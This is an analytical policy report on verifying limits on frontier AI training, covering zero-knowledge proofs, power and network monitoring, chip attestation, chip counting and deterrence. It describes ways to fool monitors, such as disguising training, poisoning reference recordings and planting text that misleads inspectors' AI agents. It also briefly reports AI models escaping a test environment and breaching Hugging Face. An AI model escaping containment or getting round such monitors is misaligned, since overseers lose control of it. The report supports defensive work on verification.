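If the prover owns the replay computer, its secrets stay on its own equipment, and the verifier receives only hashes. The verifier can confirm that some program turned a particular input into a particular output. It cannot read the program, so it needs a rule that separates training from inference by size alone.

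Reuter and colleagues propose such a rule in *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (2026). A workload is "compartmentalized" if the prover can divide it into separate pieces, each with a small input, a small output and limited computing. Answering questions fits this definition because each answer depends only on the user's text and fixed weights. Reuter and colleagues argue that a large training run cannot fit it, even with a training method designed to evade the test.

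One of the paper's co-authors has given a worked example. Reproducing an answer to a million tokens of text requires the fixed weights and about two megabytes of input, while reproducing the result of training on a trillion tokens would require about a million times as much input and computing. A cheater could try to present each training step as a separate small job, but each step starts from the state that the previous one left behind. For a large current model, that state takes up 10 to 20 terabytes, which is 5 to 10 million times the size of the two-megabyte input.

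A cheater could compress the state or update only part of the model, but would still have to overcome an enormous gap. It is harder to establish that the weights are approved ones, since the verifier never examines them. A cheater could exploit this by spreading reinforcement learning attempts over many small jobs that all look like inference, while computers elsewhere produce the new weights. Memory wipes and limits on incoming traffic might prevent this. The argument is promising enough to justify a test on real equipment, especially as the prover would have to reveal so little.

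### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for a replay computer that handles secrets. The prover commits to a set of weights and later produces a proof that those weights turned a given input into a given output. The verifier can check the proof without learning the weights, but most current systems reveal the model's general structure, such as how many layers it has.

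Producing the proofs takes far more computing time than the original computation. In the Plan A assessment's experiments on tiny models, it took more than a million times as much. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* reports a lower overhead for a system called zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one AI chip to prove a single pass over 2,048 tokens by a model with 13 billion weights. Without a proof, the same pass would take the chip roughly a third of a second, so proving it probably took a few thousand times as long. One reason for the difference is that the million-fold figure includes reproducing the chip's exact rounding, while zkLLM works with whole numbers. Proving a whole-number version of the tiny models was about ten times faster, but it left some room to hide messages in the model's output.

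Proving only a sample of requests makes this overhead more manageable. Cankaya considers a fleet of 200,000 chips that answers 17 billion requests a day with a model of the size that zkLLM tested. With 100 chips dedicated to proofs, about 11,000 could be completed a day. If none failed, verifiers could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of that day's requests were illicit. If requests are similar in size, that share would occupy about 56 chips. At the chip speed in the report's earlier examples, 56 chips would need about 14 years to perform 10²⁵ FLOP.

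Cankaya estimates that each proof for a model 100 times larger would take ten times as much computation, so 1,000 chips would have to produce proofs to give the same assurance. This assumes that the computation per proof keeps growing as slowly with model size as it did in zkLLM's tests, which covered much smaller models.

Some specialists dispute this optimism, saying that a proof for one new token must also cover all the earlier text, which could multiply the computation required by another 10,000 for a long conversation. The Plan A assessment's author thinks the prover could avoid this by committing to the model's intermediate results as it goes. But those results are much larger than a token, about 30 kilobytes each, so every unchecked step could carry more hidden data. If the verifier checks one token in a billion, as the assessment assumed, a cheater could smuggle out tens of terabytes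 before it should expect to get caught, rather than the few gigabytes originally estimated. Thirty terabytes is about 1,100 of the compressed updates described earlier, for all the racks together. That is probably too few to train a large model, though it is less reassuring than the original figure.

Software errors are a more basic risk. A zero-knowledge system translates a computation into a long list of mathematical conditions, and programmers have sometimes left conditions out. A prover who found such a gap could produce proofs of false statements that pass verification without anyone noticing.

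Most work on privacy-preserving verification concerns inference. Existing systems can also prove light adjustments to a finished model, but not the training of a large model from scratch. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) challenge the common view that such proofs are impractical. They aim to keep the overhead below 10% of the training run, which would be far lower than the overheads measured so far. Cankaya treats zero-knowledge proofs as a second choice until they mature.

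### From a rack to a data centre

Amodo Design and Lucid are trying out combinations of these tools. Amodo is building a pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips that combines network taps with DiFR, a form of replay that accepts small rounding differences and tests statistically whether the claimed model could have produced the output. DiFR can therefore work from less detailed records than exact replay needs, but slightly more cheating could go undetected.

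Lucid Computing has set up a testbed where people can attack the verification equipment. According to the company's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, the first version uses two servers with eight H100 chips each and tests three claims, including one about where the computing takes place. An independent, government-funded team at the host institute decides how to attack the system, and Lucid does not review the team's plans in advance. Lucid has agreed to publish the results even if the attacks succeed. This should produce better evidence than a company's demonstration of its own product.

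The public descriptions of both pilots explain what the companies plan to test but contain no results. Since August, researchers have published related work on monitoring electricity. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) uses measurements from an H200 and current sensors that Amodo supplied. The measurements include training hidden inside a job declared as inference, which is the kind of cheating that matters for a training limit, but they cover only one chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (October 2026) examines a whole data centre, but uses simulated data for lack of real measurements.

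There is less evidence at larger scales. Researchers have repeated a small model's output exactly, produced proofs for a medium-sized one and measured how fast individual parts can fill with numbers. They are now combining taps and replay on a single rack. A data centre with 100,000 chips has more than 6,000 times as many as Lucid Computing's first testbed, and some problems will appear only at that scale. Engineers would have to find out how often equipment fails a check even when its operator is complying, how much unexplained traffic a working site produces, and whether guards can protect thousands of cables. They cannot find this out at another of Lucid's test sites either, because it has no network for large training jobs.

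Estimates of the time remaining differ partly because they are for different goals. In August, Lucid expected to build a working version of its traffic limits "over the coming months". Astral Codex Ten estimates one or two years for Plan A's monitoring technology, and Harack and colleagues estimate a few years for a complete system. *Beyond Training* (2026) considers a simpler tool, attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about the model it is running. It estimates that companies could comply if a regulator required this for inference within two to three years. That forecast assumes a regulator dealing with companies, and a hostile government would be much better equipped than a company to forge the signature.

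The shorter estimates are plausible for simple devices, because most of the parts already exist. Zero-knowledge proofs could also improve suddenly, since reducing the computation they require is a mathematical problem with a clear measure of success, which AI systems are well suited to working on. Nobody can shorten the attack testing in the same way, because confidence that a state could not defeat the system has to come from skilled people trying to defeat it and failing. Lucid's testbed is only beginning to provide that experience.

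## Whether a state could fake what its computers are doing

Suppose a government declares a data centre to be an inference site, then orders a forbidden training run there. The verifier already knows about the chips, so the government only has to make the run look like permitted work. Those who want to wait for better verification technology doubt that today's tools could prevent this, and the AI Frontiers proposal relies on human inspectors instead. But inspectors also rely on evidence that a government could fake, so the same doubt applies to them.

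How hard the deception would be depends on the evidence that the verifier collects:

| Evidence | What the government would have to fake | Who controls the source |
|---|---|---|
| A chip's signed report | The signature, or the software that writes the report | The prover has the chip, and a chip company designed it |
| Power use | The pattern in which the chips draw electricity | The verifier owns the meter, but the prover chooses the work |
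| Recorded traffic | Permitted jobs that would have produced the same traffic | The verifier holds the commitments, and the prover stores the data |
| Company logs | Files and databases | The prover |
| Statements by staff | The account of everyone who knows about the run | The staff, whom the government can select and pressure |

### Signed reports from chips

In attestation, a chip uses a secret key stored inside it to sign a statement about what it is running. The signature proves only that someone with the key produced the statement, so an owner who extracted the key could sign false ones. Scher and Thiergart point out that such an owner could also send false reports of the chip's location.

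Businesses mostly use this technology against a milder threat than it would face under a treaty. A company that rents chips in someone else's data centre trusts the chips' manufacturer and wants protection from the data centre's operator. Under a treaty, the operator may work for a government that can study the chips in a laboratory for months and attack them physically as well as through software.

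Baker and colleagues call the record of such security features mixed at best. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module with a high security certification. Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities were found in its and AMD's versions of the technology in 2024. Engineers usually cannot repair a flaw in finished hardware, and replacing four million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues accept that today's features might prove secure enough, but they do not expect it.

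Rival states also have reason to distrust the manufacturer. If a Chinese data centre uses Huawei chips, the United States has to trust a company that answers to the Chinese government. China has the same problem with Nvidia chips in an American data centre. In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya cites an experiment in which researchers gave a chip a hidden weakness that was nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope.

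The two governments could try to design a chip together. But nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rivals could both trust, and according to Cankaya they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. One review that Cankaya quotes found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system". People who argue for waiting are therefore right that a government should not accept a limit whose only safeguard is attestation, a signature from its rival's chips. Other verification methods do not need a chip that both governments trust.

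### Power readings

AI chips measure their own power use, but the owner controls those measurements. Gargiulo (2026) notes in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that an operator could fake them or replay old ones. Even with genuine readings, disguised training can be hard to recognise. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes a program that learned to recognise training from more than 1,400 records of chip activity. Its accuracy was about 98% overall but as low as 43% on the hardest disguised jobs.

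A sensor that the verifier clamps to a power cable is harder to fool, because the operator has to change what the chips actually do. Gargiulo used one to distinguish training from inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, on models new to the detector. Some disguises made detection less reliable, but they also reduced training speed by 28% to 69%.

These detectors look for signs of training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* tests a stricter approach, in which the verifier records the current a chip draws during permitted work, then investigates anything that looks different. In tests on one chip, the monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, usually within a few seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, but a verifier could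 ignore isolated ones because a large training run would set off thousands of monitors at the same time.

The monitor's main weakness is its reference recording. If the operator secretly trains a model while the verifier is recording permitted work, the monitor may classify later training as normal. In one test, 18 five-second pieces of training among 340 pieces of permitted work were enough to hide one form of disguised training completely. Inspectors would have to know what the chips were running during the recording. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest combining power readings with temporary access to the code. A short intrusive inspection could then support a long period of less intrusive monitoring.

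A meter on a whole data centre would need less equipment. About once a second, chips in a large training run compute together and then exchange results, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* reports simulations in which a detector found this rhythm in at least 96% of five-minute recordings of undisguised training. Of eight types of disguise, only one hid training from the detector in most recordings. The strongest version of that disguise worked in 73% of recordings, but over a whole day the detector still caught 87% of the runs that used it.

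In a small experiment, training with that disguise also took 93% more computing to produce an equally good model, which would stretch the 29-day run in the earlier example to 56 days. But about one in eight of the disguised runs would have escaped this test no matter how long it continued. Some innocent work, such as processing a large batch of stored requests, also has a similar rhythm.

Power readings are also better at revealing a pattern than at measuring how much computing took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) calculates the maximum amount of computing that a given power record could hide. According to *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, total energy use sets only a weak limit on an operator who is trying to cheat. A power meter can make cheating slower and riskier, but it cannot show that a site stayed below a FLOP cap.

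### Recorded traffic

Network taps make it hard for a government to invent a cover story afterwards, because the verifier already holds commitments to the traffic. The government could instead attack the tap. If it switched the tap off, the verifier would notice that the commitments had stopped. Cankaya argues that a cheater would have to take control of the verifier's equipment and make it send plausible commitments that also passed later checks. If the agreement required the prover to keep the data long enough, the verifier could repeat those checks years later with better software, so the cheater would also have to prepare for tests that did not exist yet.

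This protection is weaker where some training is allowed. Baker and colleagues warn that a prover might fabricate the results of a training run so that they pass when the verifier repeats part of it. The prover could then use the false record to account for chip-hours that went to something else. Researchers have proposed further tests to detect this, but Baker and colleagues still list it as an unsolved problem. The verifier also learns little from taps if the traffic is encrypted and the prover does not share the key.

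### When the risk of being caught is enough

None of these methods would catch every violation, and Cankaya argues that they do not have to. The argument uses a model from *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, by the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. In it, cheating does not pay a covert adversary if:

chance of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

Monitoring equipment with known weaknesses could still be useful. If a secret training run is worth 10 units to a government, and getting caught would do it 100 units of harm through sanctions, lost chip supplies and a renewed race with its rival, then any chance of detection above 10% is enough to deter it. Unlike an open attacker, who can keep trying after each failure, a covert one loses as soon as a single attempt is detected.

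This formula assumes that the cheater keeps the gain even if it gets caught. If the verifier can stop the run before it finishes, the cheater gains only when it escapes detection. The condition then becomes:

chance of detection × cost of being caught > chance of escape × gain from cheating

The table shows how much detection each case requires. The units are arbitrary, and the cost of being caught is always 100.

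| Gain from cheating | Detection needed if the cheater keeps the gain | Detection needed if the verifier stops the run in time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | more than 10% | more than 9% |
| 50 | more than 50% | more than 33% |
| 200 | no chance is high enough | more than 67% |
| 10,000 | no chance is high enough | more than 99% |

The last row represents a government that expects a secret training run to bring decisive military superiority. Such a government might also expect its new power to protect it from punishment, which would give it less reason to fear being caught. Deterrence then depends on detecting the run early and having a way to stop it.

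It is uncertain how often a government would be in that position. If its rivals had stopped training, a single run slightly above the cap would probably give it a modest lead. Decisive superiority might take several runs, each of which could be detected. If the verifier had an independent 30% chance of catching each run, it would catch at least one of five about 83% of the time. Cankaya leaves open how many secret runs, and at what scale, would defeat the purpose of a slowdown, which matters as much as the quality of the equipment.

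Cankaya acknowledges that a government could also rehearse by building a copy of the monitoring system, testing attacks on it in secret and using only those that worked reliably. If an attack went unnoticed on 99% of days, the verifier would have about a 25% chance of noticing it over a 29-day run. If rehearsal raised the daily success rate to 99.9%, that chance would fall to about 3%.

Cankaya answers that the attack would have to defeat every layer of monitoring at once, on every attempt. Secrecy could also make rehearsal less useful. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some details of the checks, so that outside experts can look for weaknesses, while keeping other details confidential. A government can't build a copy of a check it doesn't know about. Practicing on a copy also won't show whether one of its engineers will reveal the deception.

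### Faults, false alarms and excuses

Deterrence also requires the verifier to distinguish cheating from accidental failures. With a million checks a day and one accidental failure per million, the verifier would get one false alarm a day, or 365 a year. If the year's only violation caused a single failed check, any given alarm would have less than a 0.3% chance of being the real one.

A verifier that treated every failed check as cheating would soon destroy the agreement. But if it routinely accepted technical explanations, a cheater would always have an excuse. Repeating a check removes errors that occurred during the check, but it does not help if the error was in the original computation, because the recorded output will still be wrong.

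A government could plausibly blame failed checks on accidental errors only if its violations were small. If 1% of the recorded computations were illicit and every check on one exposed it, 10,000 of the million daily checks would fail, whereas accidental errors normally cause one failure a day. Five or more accidental failures in a day would happen only about once every nine months. A government might exaggerate the normal error rate to hide cheating, which is another reason to measure it during testing.

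Gaps in the evidence are harder to interpret. If a tap stopped working for six hours, the verifier would have no failed checks to count. At the chip speed used earlier, a site with 10,000 chips could complete less than 1% of a 10²⁵ FLOP run in that time, so a cheater would need more than 100 such gaps. If the cap were 10²⁴ FLOP, a cheater would need only 12, which might look like accidental failures if they were spread over a few years. A lower cap therefore requires more reliable monitoring equipment as well as more thorough checks.

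Baker and colleagues propose a series of responses to ambiguous evidence:

1. Ask the prover for an explanation.
2. Check more samples, machines or employees in the suspicious area.
3. Use more intrusive methods, which could eventually include reading the prover's code.
4. In an extreme case, demand that the prover switch off some or all of its AI chips during the investigation.
5. Impose part of a penalty, so that a state cannot carry out a large violation through many doubtful incidents.

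Cankaya wants every investigation to find either error or malice, and cites the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as a warning against acting on ambiguous evidence. No procedure can guarantee a clear finding, so the partial penalties are an important addition. They would sometimes punish a state for an accident, and governments would have to accept that when they signed.

Proof that cheating occurred may not show who ordered it. A company could break the rules without its government's knowledge, or a government could order a violation and then blame the company. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring governments to report violations on their own territory. A government that reported a violation promptly would look less guilty than one that stayed silent, although a silent government might not have noticed the violation.

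### Forged records under inspection

The company records that inspectors would read are technically easier to forge than any evidence from secure devices. A government can make an engineer record a training job as "customer inference" without breaking a cryptographic key.

The hard part of faking what computers are doing is making the job logs, staff messages, repair reports and customer accounts all agree. In the past that would have taken a lot of people, but AI systems can write messages and code in bulk, so a small team might now produce months of consistent records. Inspectors could demand a cryptographic commitment to the logs every day, so that the company couldn't rewrite them later without being detected, but the company could still enter false information to begin with.

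Inspectors on site can compare the company's records with evidence the company did not produce. They can count the chips, trace the cables and read a power meter that they installed themselves. But they cannot tell by looking at a server whether it is training a model or answering questions. Their presence may be most valuable for protecting the monitoring equipment, since they can check that nobody has moved a sensor or added a cable.

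People are an independent source of evidence. Baker and colleagues found that OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta listed 529 for Llama 3 and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. If each person who knew about a secret run had an independent 1% chance of revealing it, the verifier would learn of the run about 95% of the time with 300 such people, but 18% of the time with 20 carefully chosen people. Loyalty or surveillance could reduce that chance further.

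A whistleblower needs a safe way to talk to the verifier. Ordinary secure messaging is not enough for someone whose government may be watching the room or have access to the computer. Baker and colleagues propose that the prover regularly send relevant employees to a building that the verifier protects. If every visit lasted the same time, the prover could not tell who had reported something. Even employees who knew of no violation could check the company's declarations about their own work and point out anything false.

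Money could encourage more people to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines their information leads to, and awarded about $600 million in 2023. Under an AI agreement, the verifier could discourage false accusations by paying only for claims it had confirmed independently. Offers of asylum might matter more to an employee who feared the state.

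Interviews can help even when nobody wants to reveal anything, because several people have to tell the same false story. A small group can do this more easily, and AI could make the group smaller by taking over engineering work. Baker and colleagues expect some people, such as managers and data centre staff, to remain involved, but fewer of them may understand what the chips are computing.

The faked-workload argument therefore applies to inspections too, but a power meter or network tap owned by the verifier would strengthen inspection where it is weakest.

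### Monitoring equipment and AI hackers

AI systems are getting better at breaking into computers. The two OpenAI models that breached Hugging Face in July 2026 first escaped a closed test environment, and monitoring equipment depends on similar barriers. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart cited a security study in which the most capable attackers were operations with about 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion. They suggested that once AI systems matched human experts, such an operation might have the equivalent of 100,000 experts.

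This would make it easier to rehearse an attack, because a government could set thousands of AI agents to work on a copy of the verifier's equipment. Devices that run complicated software would be most at risk. Hacking skill is less useful against a current sensor or a glass fibre that carries light in one direction, although the computers that interpret the signals would still need protection. For the same reason, Cankaya wants the network taps to have fixed circuits and no software. The sealed computers that repeat sampled jobs cannot be so simple, which makes them easier to attack.

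Whole-lab inspection has a related weakness, because a company could plant text in its records that misleads the inspectors' AI agents. People would have to read a random sample of what the agents had dismissed, which would take up much of the time the agents were supposed to save.

Defenders can use the same AI systems to find flaws before they install a device, but an attacker can use a newer model a year later to find flaws they missed. Software updates can fix some of these flaws, but flaws in the hardware may require replacing the device. An agreement would therefore have to let the verifier replace its devices regularly, and the prover would want to inspect each new one for spying equipment before allowing it into the data centre.

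## Whether hidden chips would defeat either method

Inspectors and monitoring devices can only watch places the verifier knows about. A government with 50,000 chips in a building its rival had never noticed would not need to forge a job log or attack a tap. Whole-lab inspection and every design for privacy-preserving verification therefore depend on a reliable chip count.

Each method helps a little against undeclared sites, but someone still has to find them. Inspectors who read a company's purchase orders, or notice that a team of engineers has disappeared, may find a lead to one. Devices that monitor declared inference could make it hard for a secret project to use the best permitted models to do research, which the AI Futures Project considers a serious handicap for a cheater.

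Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examined eight proposals for international agreements and found that most of their detail concerns chips the verifier already knows about. They expect governments to be able to control known chips and track new ones even if the limit on training is very low. They expect finding hidden chips to become impossible first.

### How to count chips

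A count would start with production, which depends on very few companies besides TSMC. Only three (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Auditors could compare a chipmaker's reported output with its purchases of memory, so a company that lied about one would have to lie about the other too. They would then use sales records to follow the chips to their owners, and compare the total with what each country had declared:

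unaccounted chips = chips produced − chips declared and checked − chips shown to be destroyed

Any estimate of hidden chips is a small difference between large numbers, so small errors in those numbers matter. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, so a 2% error would be about 400,000 chips.

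Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China without identifying the companies. The other 3.4 million or so belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of the remainder, leaving around a million chips, or about 5% of the total, unaccounted for.

A chip's owner is also easier to identify than the building it is in. Epoch AI has located only 15% of the chips, although it looked only for large data centres and used only public sources. Governments would locate more because they could demand company records.

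Satellites and electricity records can help find undeclared sites, but they work much better for large ones. The table shows Koopmanschap and Barten's findings for three sizes of site, measured in H100 chips or their equivalent. The last column gives estimates from 2023 of how many data centres use at least that much power.

| Chips at the site | Power | What is visible from above | Data centres at least this large |
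|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual on a building this small | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 |

In one test of satellite images, a program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones. This is a single public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but none of the owners in the test was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips that a state was actively concealing, though they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. Electricity records have the further weakness that a verifier would need the cooperation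 of utilities in the country it suspects.

For these reasons, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking the chips instead of searching for secret data centres. Intelligence agencies and whistleblowers would then have to find any chips the count had missed.

### Smuggling and Chinese production

US export controls, which have aimed to keep advanced chips out of China since 2022, are the nearest thing to a real test of chip tracking, and the results are discouraging. Gregory Allen's *Written Testimony* to the House of Representatives' science committee describes interviews The Information conducted in 2024 with people from eight smuggling networks. Each network provided evidence of completed H100 chip deals worth more than $100 million. At $30,000 a chip, the eight networks would have moved about 27,000 chips, or fewer if they charged a premium. At the speed used in this report's earlier examples,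 27,000 chips could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in 11 days.

Some smugglers have tampered with the serial-number labels that a count would rely on. Best AI Tools' *China's theft of American AI tech is becoming more brazen* describes a surveillance video in which a defendant uses a hair dryer to swap them. Swapped labels could fool an inspector who checked only the labels, so the random checks that Scher and Thiergart propose would have to include opening some machines and reading the chips' electronic IDs.

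Export controls differ from a treaty because China never agreed to them. A government that had signed a limit could declare its smuggled chips and lose little. But those chips would also be the easiest to leave out of a declaration, since the manufacturer's records would show a buyer in another country. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests that methods for checking where exported chips have gone could later help monitor an international agreement, if someone investigates failed checks.

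Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad are a smaller problem because they sit in commercial data centres that a count should find, though the count would not show who was using them. The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* explains that many Chinese developers turned to rented computing, especially in South-East Asia, after Washington tightened its rules in 2023. A US rule that took effect on November 19 covers overseas data centres that provide large amounts of advanced computing to companies based in China. According to Lin (2026), in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, some existing providers must get permission by February 17, 2027, to continue. Their applications should give Washington a better record of who uses which chips.

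China's own production is harder to count from outside. According to IFP's *The H20 Problem*, Huawei used shell companies to buy from TSMC more than two million advanced dies, the pieces of silicon at the heart of a chip. That would be enough for about a million processors if each used two dies. The US government learned of the purchases only afterwards, even though TSMC had made the dies itself. A count based on the declared customers of Western suppliers and their partners would have missed all of these dies.

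Chinese chips remain weaker and scarcer than American ones, Kyle Chan told a House committee in April in his *Written Testimony*, but China is trying to build almost every part of the supply chain at home. The Straits Times reports that DeepSeek is said to be training its next flagship models on Huawei chips, and that Alibaba is using chips it designed itself. An analyst quoted by Lin says that China still struggles to supply enough computing for training, and that 2027 will show whether Huawei's systems can sustain long runs. As American restrictions push Chinese developers towards domestic chips, China alone holds more of the world's chip production records, which complicates verification.

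Outsiders can learn something without those records. Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) used open sources to identify more than 750 exaFLOPS of planned Chinese computing capacity, well above official targets. That would equal about 750,000 H100s if the figures use comparable units. But a count based on announcements can include data centres that aren't yet working, and it would miss secret ones. Foreign auditors would need access to Chinese chip factories and their past records to produce a dependable count. China would want the same access to TSMC and Nvidia, because it has even less reason to trust an American count of American chips.

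### How much a government could hide

The AI Futures Project has made the most detailed public estimate of the chips that would remain hidden under a serious agreement. It assumes that China competently diverts chips for a year before the deal, and that the United States competently carries out Plan A's measures. According to Astral Codex Ten, these include auditing the few chip factories, tracing past sales through the makers' customer records, and looking for data centres too large to hide.

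Based on its model, the group puts an 80% chance on China having hidden between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute at the start of the deal without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation. The discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* gives a median of 1.5 million hidden H100-equivalents, before allowing for later discovery. That is a very large number by today's standards, but the scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world by the start of 2029.

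Even a well-run secret project would have about one thirtieth of the compute that leading laboratories had before the deal. The AI Futures Project combined this estimate with models of how quickly AI improves with a given amount of compute and how long secret sites stay secret. It estimated about a 10% chance that a covert project would build AI better than top human experts before 2040 without being detected. It puts the chance that the deal collapses or badly weakens by then at about 50%, so in its view hidden chips are the smaller danger.

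The group argues that a covert project would take more than a decade, even though it could read almost all of the world's AI research, which Plan A would publish, because progress depends heavily on compute. In the group's scenario, a covert Chinese project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, one four-hundredth of the world's total. A training method that needed far less compute could undermine this reasoning. The group thinks such advances are rare, but its members disagreed about covert projects while writing the plan and remain very uncertain.

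I would not apply the percentages directly to the present.

They assume audits and intelligence work that no government has yet carried out, so the range describes what a good count might achieve. The public data, by contrast, leave about 5% of today's chips unaccounted for.

A stricter limit is easier to check at declared sites, but it also makes hidden chips more valuable. Under Plan A, the declared sites keep improving their models, so a secret project with 100,000 chips would probably stay behind them. If the rest of the world had shut down AI development completely, the same project could slowly take the lead.

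### Training spread over many small sites

A cheater might avoid large sites by linking many small clusters. MIRI's draft treaty forbids owners from training on linked clusters that each fall below the registration threshold of 16 H100 chips. But inspectors who found one small cluster might not be able to tell that it was part of a secret network, and its owner could deny it.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) examines this gap by reviewing published experiments on distributed training and using a simulator to predict how well the approach would work at larger scales. The results persuaded MIRI to change the registration rule so that owners would also have to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI estimates that this would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale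 model and force the cheater to use five times as many sites.

The additional sites matter more than the cost, which a rich government could afford. MIRI expects such a network to need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one. With 20,000 sites and one technician for every 100, there would be 200 technicians. At the 1% chance per person assumed earlier, the network would have an 87% chance of being revealed. Surprise inspections might also find evidence linking one site to the others.

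Spreading chips across many sites hides them from satellites, but the cheater would still have to keep them all off the register. With ten chips at each site, the network would need 200,000 chips, about 1% of today's total. MIRI considers it highly unlikely that such an operation could stay secret. That judgement is reasonable for frontier-scale training across tens of thousands of sites, although it rests on a simulation of something nobody has tried.

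Medium-sized sites look more worrying. Scher and Thiergart warn that several data centres of, say, 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together. Each would be too small for satellites to detect reliably, and together they would need far fewer than 20,000 staff. To catch this, a verifier would depend mainly on the chip count and on intelligence gathering.

### How little computing a violation needs

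Whether a given number of hidden chips matters depends on the limit. The table shows how long a secret project would need to reach three possible limits. It assumes that each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, as in the earlier examples, and that the chips work together without losing any time.

| Hidden chips | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 7.9 years |
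| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 29 days |

Even the AI Futures Project's optimistic figure of 0.1% would be about 20,000 of today's chips, which could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in two weeks. A chip count is unlikely to be accurate enough to guarantee that a determined state never completes a run of that size. It can do more to prevent a secret programme that rivals what the leading companies had, because such a programme needs many experiments as well as a final run.

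A higher limit would be easier to enforce against hidden chips, but it might not restrict much. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten examined set a ceiling on training. MIRI's is 10²⁴ FLOP, another is 10²⁵, and two are 10²⁷. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) reports from that statement that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. A ceiling of 10²⁷ would have allowed all of those models.

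Better algorithms make the problem worse each year. A government that wanted to train a 10²⁶ FLOP model in six months would need about 16,000 hidden chips today, enough to fill a site that satellites could probably find. MIRI's drafters cite an estimate that the computing required to train the same model falls threefold a year. At that rate, about 1,800 chips would be enough after two years. At IFP's estimate of tenfold a year, about 160 would be. Either site would be too small for satellites to pick out reliably.

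Both rates come from a period of unrestricted research, so they should be lower under an agreement that slowed research. Lowering the limit each year to keep up would mean that smaller and smaller hidden clusters could exceed it.

A secret project might not need to train a model from the beginning. It could start from a model whose weights were already public and use its hidden chips for reinforcement learning, which can greatly improve a model after pre-training. ITHome gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which were almost equally good at predicting text after pre-training, yet scored 127 and 149 on an index of overall ability. MIRI's treaty sets a lower limit for this later stage of training, 10²³ FLOP, but 1,000 hidden chips could reach it in less than three days.

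Hidden chips therefore weaken inspection and privacy-preserving devices equally, and better devices at declared sites would not help. But waiting for those devices could do harm. In the AI Futures Project's estimate, a cheater has one year to divert chips, and a government that expected a limit several years from now would have longer. In the meantime, factories would make millions more chips that nobody was tracking for this purpose.

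## What secrets inspectors would learn, and whether rivals would accept it

Human inspectors and monitoring devices both need a government's permission to enter its data centres. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) offer a theory of when rivals will give it. Arms races are expensive, and a state can prove that it is not arming by giving its rival enough access. Coe and Vaynman argue that states rarely do so because access also reveals things unrelated to the agreement, which the rival could use in a war or a renewed arms race.

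An agreement with inspections therefore has to satisfy two conditions. Monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating. It must also reveal so little of military value that the inspecting state would rather keep the agreement than exploit what it has learned. Together:

monitoring needed to deter cheating ≤ monitoring the inspected state can safely allow

Suppose deterring a secret training run takes an 80% chance of detecting it, but the most intrusive checks the inspected state can safely allow would detect it only 60% of the time. Under these conditions, no agreement is possible, even if both governments would be better off with one. Satellites and spies might raise the chance of detection to 80% without anyone's permission. A looser limit might make a single violation less valuable, so that a 60% chance was enough to deter it. Or a better verification tool might improve detection without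 revealing more of the inspected state's secrets.

The theory strongly supports work on privacy-preserving tools. Coe and Vaynman show that if monitoring gave the rival no military advantage, some level of monitoring would always make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat. But they assume that enough access will expose any cheating, which is doubtful for AI because chips can be hidden.

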